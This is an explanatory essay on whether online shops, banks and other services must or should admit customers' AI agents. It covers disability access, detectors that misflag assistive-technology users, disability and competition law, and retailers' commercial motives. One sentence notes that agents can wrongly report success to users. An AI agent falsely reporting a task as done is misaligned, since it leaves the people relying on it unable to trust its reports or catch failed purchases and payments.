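Disability organisations have so far focused on the websites themselves. In July, the National Federation of the Blind (2026), the largest American organisation of blind people, passed resolutions on CAPTCHAs, inaccessible hiring tests and AI tools that write inaccessible code, but it did not use any of them to ask services to admit agents.

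### The labels that agents and screen readers share

When a browser opens a page, it builds an accessibility tree, a simplified list of what the page contains. Each entry can have a name, a role and a state, as Flanagan (2026) explains in *AI Agents, Accessibility, and an Uncertain Future for the Web*. On the kettle's page, one entry might have the name "Add to cart", the role "button" and the state "enabled". A screen reader announces these words, and many agents read them to decide what to click. If the designer leaves out the name, the screen reader has nothing useful to announce and the agent has to guess what the button does from its position or appearance.

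A11y explained reports that AudioEye, which sells accessibility services, tested how accessibility affects agents in 1,560 attempts on six websites. On the site with the most accessibility problems, repairs raised the agents' completion rate from 31 to 96 percent. AudioEye has an interest in that result, which comes from the worst of the six sites, but it is plausible that accessibility repairs help agents.

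Shops that want agents' business therefore have a new reason to label their buttons. Google's Lighthouse, a tool that grades websites, now scores how well agents can use a site and partly reuses its accessibility checks, according to Cerovac (2026), in *Will agentic browsing scoring actually help accessibility for people?*

Disabled people may not benefit when websites are made easier for AI to use. Tech Policy Press' *The Web Is Being Made Accessible for AI, Not People* argues that the needs of AI and disabled users overlap less than they appear to. It points out that some developers now offer AI visitors the concise, structured text that blind users have requested for decades. A shop could build a separate API for agents and leave its product pages unchanged. Flanagan thinks it is too early to know whether disabled users will benefit.

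Disabled people can look like agents to a detector that judges visitors by how they type, scroll and move the pointer. A person who navigates by keyboard may not move the pointer at all, a screen reader can jump from heading to heading, and dictation software can enter a whole phrase at once. W3C reports that reCAPTCHA has fallen back to the traditional, inaccessible puzzle for people who navigate by keyboard. Some users who relied on the audio version got a message instead, saying that their computer might be "sending automated queries".

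A detector's overall false alarm rate can hide a much higher rate among disabled users. If one human visitor in a hundred uses a screen reader, a detector could flag half of those people and half a percent of everyone else, and its overall false alarm rate would still be about 1 percent. A shop that plans to refuse flagged visitors should first test the detector on people who use assistive technology. Otherwise its ban on agents may shut out disabled customers who have never used an agent.

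### Whether disability law could require access

No well-known court or regulatory decision settles whether a service must allow an AI agent because a disabled customer needs it. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity involved other laws, so the answer has to come from older rules and cases.

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) requires businesses open to the public to make reasonable changes to their policies when a disabled person needs them, unless a change would fundamentally alter the service. In *PGA Tour v. Martin* (2001), the Supreme Court applied this rule to a professional golfer whose circulatory disorder made walking the course painful and dangerous. The tour required players to walk, but the Court held that it had to let him ride in a cart because walking wasn't essential to the game.

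A customer could argue similarly that clicking by hand isn't essential to buying a kettle. It would be harder to show that they need the agent. A site that is impossible to use with a screen reader would be good evidence, but one that is only slow to use with one might not be enough.

Courts also disagree about which websites the ADA covers. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit applied it to Domino's website, which takes orders for physical restaurants. In 2015 the same court had rejected a claim against eBay by a deaf woman who couldn't register as a seller because eBay verified sellers by telephone. The judges reasoned that eBay's services had no connection to a physical place. A blind customer might therefore have a better claim against Walmart than against eBay.

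Federal rules have done little to clear this up. According to the National Federation of the Blind, rules for business websites have stalled. In April 2026, the Department of Justice delayed its rules for state and local governments four days before they were due to take effect. Those rules could matter to a user who gets electricity from a city-owned company. Access Information News (2026) reports that the federation has sued over the delay.

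Britain's Equality Act 2010 looks more promising for users. When a service's practice puts disabled people at a substantial disadvantage, the service must take reasonable steps to avoid that disadvantage. The duty is anticipatory, so the service must plan for disabled customers instead of waiting for one to complain. A ban on agents could be such a practice. A court would then presumably weigh the cost and security risk of admitting agents, and ask whether something else, such as a good telephone service, would remove the disadvantage.

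The European Accessibility Act, which has applied since 28 June 2025, covers online shops and consumer banking, though it exempts very small service companies. Services must meet its design requirements even if no customer asks them to. Disabled people must be able to complete identification, security and payment steps, so a bank whose only login test is a picture puzzle is probably in breach. The Act's definition of assistive technology includes software that compensates for an impairment, which could describe an agent. But the Act doesn't clearly give customers a right to choose their own agent.

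### "We will fix the site instead"

A service can argue that it owes disabled customers a usable website but doesn't have to admit their agents. American rules partly support this argument, because a business can generally choose how it communicates with disabled customers as long as the method works.

The answer is convincing only if the site is usable now. *AI Is Breaking the Web Faster Than It's Fixing It* (Gullo, 2026) cites an annual scan of a million popular home pages, which found accessibility failures on 95.9 percent of them in 2026, up from 94.8 percent in 2025. Some failures are minor, such as faint text, so the figure doesn't mean that blind people can't use 95.9 percent of sites. But it suggests that a site that promises to fix its failures may take a long time to do so.

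A bank that refuses agents on this ground should be able to show that blind customers can pay a bill on its site today. If they can't, the bank would need a serious security reason to turn away agents until the site is fixed, because repairs planned for next year won't help someone whose bill is due on Friday. Once the site works for blind customers, they lose their strongest argument for admitting agents, but other disabled people may still need an agent. A site can meet every WCAG rule and still exhaust a person who types with a single switch or confuse someone with a brain injury.

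Admitting agents carries the opposite risk, that services will stop fixing accessibility problems on their sites. Agents can wrongly report success, and customers need a page they can use to check the result. A11y explained concludes that the evidence doesn't justify replacing accessible websites with agents. A service shouldn't be able to defend an inaccessible checkout by pointing out that agents can use it.

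### An exemption that reveals a disability

A shop that refused agents in general but exempted those of disabled customers would have to know who is disabled. W3C notes that proposals for disabled people to register separately raise concerns about privacy and stigma, and that disabled people usually oppose them strongly.

hCaptcha, a widely used alternative to reCAPTCHA, already has a scheme of this kind. A blind user registers an email address, completes a verification that can involve text messages, and receives a cookie that is supposed to excuse them from the visual tests. The National Federation of the Blind condemned it in July 2026. The federation's resolution describes a cookie that expires, that browsers' privacy settings often block and that can fail without any warning. The person gives up some privacy and may still not get in.

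A gentler version could follow American rules for physical premises. Some people with mobility disabilities use Segways, which many other people ride for fun. A business generally has to admit a disabled person's Segway unless it can show a real safety problem. It may ask for a "credible assurance" that the person needs the device because of a disability, but it may not ask about the disability itself, and it usually has to accept the person's word.

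An online shop that blocks agents could exempt customers who tick a box to say they are disabled. But anyone could tick the box, and if many people did so falsely, the exemption would in effect admit agents for anyone willing to lie. If the shop demanded proof instead, it would collect medical information that it doesn't need to make a sale. Either way, the customer's answer could stay on their account for years.

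A rule that admits everybody's agents on the same conditions avoids these problems. The service can still limit requests, restrict payments to approved payees and stop an agent that misbehaves. The federation's preferred replacement for CAPTCHAs, a proof-of-work test, similarly treats people and agents alike. The visitor's computer solves a calculation in the background, which takes little computing for one shopper but a lot for someone making millions of requests.

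An exemption could still be worthwhile when a service has a strong reason to refuse most agents for now. For example, a bank might invite disabled customers to join a trial before it admits anyone else's agents. W3C treats such voluntary schemes differently from compulsory registration, and customers who chose not to join would be no worse off.

### Confirmation that disabled users can complete

A general policy of admitting agents helps disabled customers only if they can also pass the checks that come with it. The American Council of the Blind's *2026 Resolutions* (2026) describe how Amazon sometimes verifies callers to its Disability Access Line by having them open a link in a text message and find a button on a web page. Many blind customers find this difficult or impossible, especially when they are calling on the same phone.

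The council asks Amazon to offer several methods, including one-time codes, approval in an app, email and telephone. A bank that wants customers to confirm their agents' payments should do the same, though it would have to leave out email if the agent can read the customer's mailbox. No single method suits everyone, because not all blind people have a smartphone, deaf people can't use a voice call, and fingerprint readers fail for some older people.

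A payment prompt that expires after thirty seconds may close before a blind customer has heard the payee's name and found the approve button. At an ordinary pace of 150 words a minute, a screen reader speaks about 75 words in that time.

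## Whether blocking protects users or the service's business

A shop that lets its approval prompts expire after thirty seconds may want to stop thieves or may just want fewer agents. Critics suspect that companies imposed many of the 2026 blocks for business reasons. International Business Times' *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (2026) compares the two largest American retailers. Amazon wants shoppers to use the agent it built, while Walmart admits other companies' agents on its own terms. Stolen passwords and prompt injection threaten both companies, so security alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

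A lot of money may depend on the outcome. Americans spent $340.2 billion online in the second quarter, about 17 percent of all retail sales, according to Census Bureau figures that International Business Times cites. It also cites an estimate by McKinsey, which advises retailers, that agents could handle $900 billion to $1 trillion of American retail revenue by 2030. That is two-thirds to three-quarters of what Americans now spend online in a year. The estimate seems high, since neither retailer has shown that shoppers are ready to let an agent pay, but retailers may act on it anyway.

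### What a shop loses when an agent does the shopping

Someone who searches for a kettle on Amazon sees kettles whose sellers paid for a good position, and then suggestions for things to buy with the kettle. An agent can ignore both. Goswami expects retailers like Amazon to resist agents because these retailers want human attention they can sell to advertisers.

Amazon reported about $56 billion in advertising revenue for 2024, nearly 9 percent of its sales. Some of that came from video and other advertising that shopping agents don't threaten. EMARKETER, a market research firm, considers Amazon "understandably reluctant" to hurt this business. Walmart's advertising brought in about $4.4 billion in its 2025 financial year, less than 1 percent of its revenue. Of the two, Amazon has more advertising revenue to lose, and it is the one that blocks agents. But two companies are a very small sample,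 and Amazon, as the market leader, also has less to gain from a new way of shopping than its challengers do.

Advertising may also adapt to agents. Walmart (2025) wrote that agents may be less attracted to pictures meant to stir emotions, and that it would need advertising strategies designed for agents. For example, a seller could pay a shop to include its kettle in the list the shop gives an agent. The shop would keep its advertising income, but the user might never learn that the seller had paid for the recommendation.

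Shops also worry about losing their direct relationship with customers, which Bishop sees as part of a larger industry fight. If people ask Muse for a kettle, Meta learns what they want and can send them to a different shop next time. Walmart has tried to admit agents without giving up that relationship. Constellation Research's *Walmart's agentic commerce vision* quotes a Walmart executive describing outside agents working with Walmart's own agent to create a "Walmart-powered experience" inside other companies' products. AiSeek's *Walmart opens Black Friday shopping through Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026), an automated news summary, reports that Muse can't see a customer's Walmart shopping history. That rule protects the customer's privacy and keeps valuable data away from Meta.

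Other services want agents' makers to pay or become partners. Yelp admits agents whose makers license its data, and eBay bans "buy-for-me" agents but allows some approved partners, according to EMARKETER's *eBay’s agent ban signals the next battle in agentic commerce*.

### Williams-Sonoma and its own assistant

In October 2026, Williams-Sonoma, the cookware retailer that owns the furniture chain Pottery Barn, emailed its customers new terms. They forbid customers to let any agent, assistant or AI-enabled software use their accounts or buy things for them without the company's written permission, as KQED's *Too Many Bots in the Kitchen?* (2026) reported. The terms allow the company to block an outside program "including where you have purported to authorize such access". They also make customers responsible for everything that happens in their accounts, whether they authorised it or not.

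The only agent still allowed on the site appears to be Olive, the company's own "AI Sous Chef". Customers who use Olive buy at three times the rate of those who don't, according to Doerer (2026), in *Williams-Sonoma AI assistants drive customer engagement*. The company's technology chief said use of Olive had risen 700 percent since the start of the year and revenue tied to it had risen 620 percent, according to PYMNTS's *Williams-Sonoma's AI Assistant Triples Shopper Purchases*.

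These figures don't show that Olive causes the extra sales, because someone who asks which kettle suits an induction hob probably already means to buy one. The growth figures also imply that revenue per use fell by about 10 percent. Still, a company that believes Olive increases sales has a clear reason to keep rival assistants out.

In February, Williams-Sonoma joined a trial of advertisements in ChatGPT, according to Retail Technology's *Williams-Sonoma to test ChatGPT ads* (2026). The company evidently wants chatbots to send it shoppers but not to do the buying.

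The company could defend this distinction on security grounds, since an advertisement never enters a customer's account and Olive doesn't require another company to store the customer's password. But the ban also seems to cover an agent that buys a kettle as a guest, and an agent in the customer's own browser that never receives the password. The risk of stolen logins can't explain those parts. Williams-Sonoma may have other reasons, but it didn't respond to KQED in time for publication.

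### When Amazon's agent shops elsewhere

Amazon's "Buy for Me" feature, which it began testing in April 2025, puts Amazon in the same position as Meta with Muse. When a shopper picks another merchant's product in the Amazon app, Amazon's agent places the order on that merchant's website, using the shopper's name, address and payment details.

The merchants began complaining around the start of 2026. Some did not know Amazon had listed their products until they received orders from unfamiliar addresses ending in "buyforme.amazon". Others said the listings contained mistakes or offered products they no longer had in stock, and some had chosen not to sell through Amazon. Amazon replied that the feature helps customers discover other businesses and that merchants can opt out by email.

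Amazon complained that Meta hadn't told it about Muse. *Amazon asks Meta to remove it from the Muse AI agent experience* (James, 2026) pointed out that Amazon was itself "no stranger to the opt-out approach". Merchants who discovered Amazon's Buy for Me through a strange order could make the same complaint about Amazon.

Amazon's other complaint, that Meta refused to leave when asked, is easier to defend. A rule that agents may enter until a shop objects would permit both Buy for Me and the block on Muse. It would favour large companies, though, because a small merchant may not notice an agent for months. It would also let a shop object for reasons unrelated to protecting customers.

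Buy for Me makes it hard for Amazon to argue that buying through agents is too dangerous in general, because Amazon evidently believes that an agent can safely enter a customer's address and card details on another shop's website. To justify blocking Muse, Amazon has to point to specific faults in it, as it does when it objects to the storage of passwords.

### The retailers that made agreements with Meta

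Besides Walmart and Best Buy, Meta has made agreements with Gap and Sephora. Fourteen retail and travel companies, including Marks & Spencer, Sainsbury's and easyJet, joined Muse's British launch in November, according to Business Quarter's *Meta brings agentic commerce to Britain* (2026).

These agreements are fairly good evidence that a large retailer can work with Muse. They are weaker evidence that Amazon should have allowed Muse in its original form, because a partner can arrange safer access. Walmart announced its gateway and agent profiles about six weeks after Muse's launch. Amazon could presumably build something similar.

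Meta's partners have commercial motives too, since a sale that Amazon turns away may go to one of them. An agent that can shop only with its maker's partners is also less useful to the customer. Muse can't guarantee the best possible price if it can't check Amazon. EMARKETER cites a YouGov poll in which 42 percent of American adults said they were somewhat or very likely to let an agent buy for them if it could guarantee that price.

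### What agents cost a service

Businesses do have real costs to point to, though many of the available figures come from companies with an interest in them.

Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent generates 20 times as much traffic as a person, but the paper doesn't name the platforms or explain how they counted. A platform that wants to restrict agents has reason to quote a high number. The figure is still plausible, since an agent shopping for a kettle may open forty pages where a person would open two. If it is right, and agents do 2 percent of the tasks on a site, total traffic is 38 percent higher than if people did them all. If agents do 10 percent, traffic nearly triples.

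The other figure, from Cloudflare's review of 2025, is that training crawlers produced up to 32 times as much traffic as bots acting for users. Cloudflare sees only the sites that use its services, and it sells tools for blocking crawlers and charging them. The ratio is a peak, not an average, and probably misses agents that look like ordinary Chrome browsers. It may also have fallen as agents became more popular in 2026.

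Both figures could be correct, because one compares an agent with a person doing a single task and the other compares all the traffic from two kinds of bot. At a ratio of 32 to 1, a site that blocked all users' agents but no training crawlers would remove only about 3 percent of the combined traffic from agents and crawlers. A site operator mainly worried about load should therefore start with the crawlers.

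The extra traffic may also cost less than it seems. Suppose a person opens 10 pages to buy a kettle and an agent opens 200. Even if serving 1,000 pages cost the shop a dollar, which is probably an overestimate, the agent's visit would cost 20 cents. A limit on requests could reduce that cost, or a small fee could cover it.

In 2000, a federal court ordered Bidder's Edge, a website that gathered listings from many auction sites, to stop crawling eBay. Its crawler produced about 1.5 percent of eBay's daily traffic, according to Pattison and colleagues. It also helped bidders find the same goods on rival sites, so eBay had reason to block it both to reduce the load on its servers and to limit competition.

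LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells fraud-detection services, estimated in 2025 that each dollar of fraud costs American merchants $4.61, including fees, replacement goods and investigations. The estimate covers all fraud, so it doesn't show that agents commit more of it than people do. A shop that gives fraud as its reason for banning agents should be able to compare the fraud rates of agents and people on its own site.

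Publishers have a better argument about advertising than shops do. A shop can still make a sale if nobody sees its advertisements, but a free news site may earn nothing from such a visit. An agent that fetches only a page's code may not load the advertisements at all. The Pew Research Center, a nonprofit organisation, found in 2025 that people clicked on an ordinary Google result in 8 percent of searches with an AI summary and 15 percent of those without one. The study didn't cover agents, and the searches with summaries may have involved different kinds of questions from those without. But it gives publishers good reason to expect fewer human visitors.

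Pattison and colleagues answer that this complaint "rings rather hollow" coming from large platforms, which publishers have accused of republishing their content and taking their revenue. They expect licences to replace some of the lost income, along with tiny payments, such as two cents for an article, that agents could negotiate without bothering their users. They accept that advertising could collapse before such payments become common, and would allow restrictions based on cost in the meantime. This is hard to reconcile with their view that a site may not ban agents to preserve an advertising model, unless the restrictions are fees or limits.

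### Why American competition law offers limited help

A company whose agent is blocked by an online shop might accuse the shop of protecting its own assistant from competition. Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against monopolies, forbids companies from gaining or keeping a monopoly by improperly excluding rivals. This rules out many complaints, because a shop like Williams-Sonoma has no monopoly on cookware. But in a lawsuit filed in 2023, the FTC argues that Amazon has monopoly power in online retail, which Amazon denies.

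Even a monopolist can usually refuse to help its competitors. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a customer of a Verizon competitor claimed that Verizon had served its competitors badly to drive their customers away. A telecommunications law required Verizon to share its network, but the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not. The judges worried that forced sharing would discourage companies from building networks and that courts would set the terms badly. Amazon could make the same arguments about its store, which no statute currently requires it to open to other companies' agents.

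*Aspen Skiing* (1985) is the main exception. One company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and for years sold a joint pass with the owner of the fourth. It then ended the arrangement and refused to sell its rival lift tickets even at the normal retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company, partly because the company seemed willing to give up profits to hurt the smaller resort. In *Trinko*, the Court placed that case at or near the outer limit of antitrust liability.

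Meta would have trouble using this exception, because Amazon had no earlier arrangement with Muse to end. Meta could argue that Muse, like the smaller resort, offers to pay the full retail price. But Amazon probably gives up little profit by blocking Muse, because it will still sell the same kettle to the same customer if they order it by hand. The case would be closer to *Aspen* if a retailer had profitably admitted an agent for a year, then blocked it when launching its own assistant.

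Pattison and colleagues see another possibility in cases about redesigned products. C.R. Bard, a maker of medical equipment, modified its biopsy gun so that other companies' needles no longer fitted. In 1998 an appeals court upheld a finding that this was anticompetitive. Similarly, a shop might be liable if it rearranged its checkout page only to confuse rival agents. But the shop could usually reply that the change also stops malicious bots, which might well be true.

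The FTC can also act against deceptive or unfair practices without proving that a company has a monopoly. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects their choice. Suppose a shop sells an annual membership with the promise "shop any way you like", then secretly sends error pages to members' AI agents. Some members might not have joined if they had known, so the FTC would have a plausible case.

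The FTC can treat a practice as unfair if it causes consumers substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid, and if that harm isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A small harm to many people can be substantial. If hidden blocks delay 500,000 users by ten minutes each, and their time is worth $20 an hour, they lose about $1.7 million worth of time. But the FTC would struggle to prove unfairness if the service had a real security reason for the block.

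A service can avoid most of this danger by announcing its ban, as Williams-Sonoma did. The FTC's existing powers are therefore better suited to exposing secret refusals than to getting agents admitted. Pattison and colleagues also doubt that the FTC could create a general right of access by issuing a rule, since appeals courts struck down two of its major rules in 2025. Requiring services to admit agents would probably take new legislation, such as Warner's bill.

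### How to recognise a pretext

Outsiders can check whether a ban on AI agents fits the reason the company gives for it, even though they can't see the company's motives and a ban can protect both customers and profits.

The security case for blocking an agent is weaker if the service admits its own agents, or those of paying partners, that carry the same risk. Payment doesn't make an agent safer, but a contract can require security audits and make the partner cover losses. If the service refuses another agent whose maker accepts the same security terms but doesn't pay for access, it is probably selling access instead of managing a risk. Yelp may be justified in selling access, since its product is its reviews, but it shouldn't describe the restriction as a security measure.

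It also helps to ask whether a rate limit, a fee or a confirmation prompt would solve the problem, as Pattison and colleagues propose in their proportionality test. If a shop says it bans agents because of server load but rejects an agent that offers to make only one request a minute, load probably isn't the real reason. A fee should cover what the agent costs the shop. If it also replaces lost advertising revenue, the shop should admit that it is protecting its income.

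Finally, the service should publish the ban and its reason. Customers and competitors can then compare the reason with what the company does, though it could still be a pretext. A shop could even say that it refuses agents because advertising keeps its prices down, and customers could decide whether they believe it.

The table applies these checks to some of the refusals of 2026.

| Refusal | Whose agents does the service admit? | Would a limit, fee or confirmation be enough? | Is the refusal public? |
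|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon blocks Muse | Its own | For load and returns, but not for stored passwords | Yes |
| Williams-Sonoma bans customers' agents | Apparently only its own | Probably, at least for guest purchases | Yes, but the company gave KQED no reason |
| eBay bans "buy-for-me" agents | Some approved partners' | Probably, for single purchases | Yes |
| JPMorgan blocks agents that use shared passwords | None that log in this way, though approved data providers can read accounts | No, because the password would still be exposed | Yes |
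| Delta stops agents from booking | Unknown | Unknown | Delta has given no reason |

JPMorgan's refusal looks most like protection, because it targets a dangerous method of access and customers have a safer way to share their data, though JPMorgan has a commercial interest in that safer method, since Plaid now pays for access. Williams-Sonoma's ban looks more like a business decision, because it prohibits much more than it would need to in order to address any risks that other agents pose and Olive doesn't.

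Amazon's motives are harder to judge. It reasonably objects that Muse stores passwords and doesn't identify itself, but its terms would also let it exclude an agent with neither fault. Meta could test Amazon's sincerity by having Muse identify itself, stop storing Amazon passwords and ask the customer to approve each order. If Amazon still refused orders placed through Muse, security would no longer be a convincing explanation.
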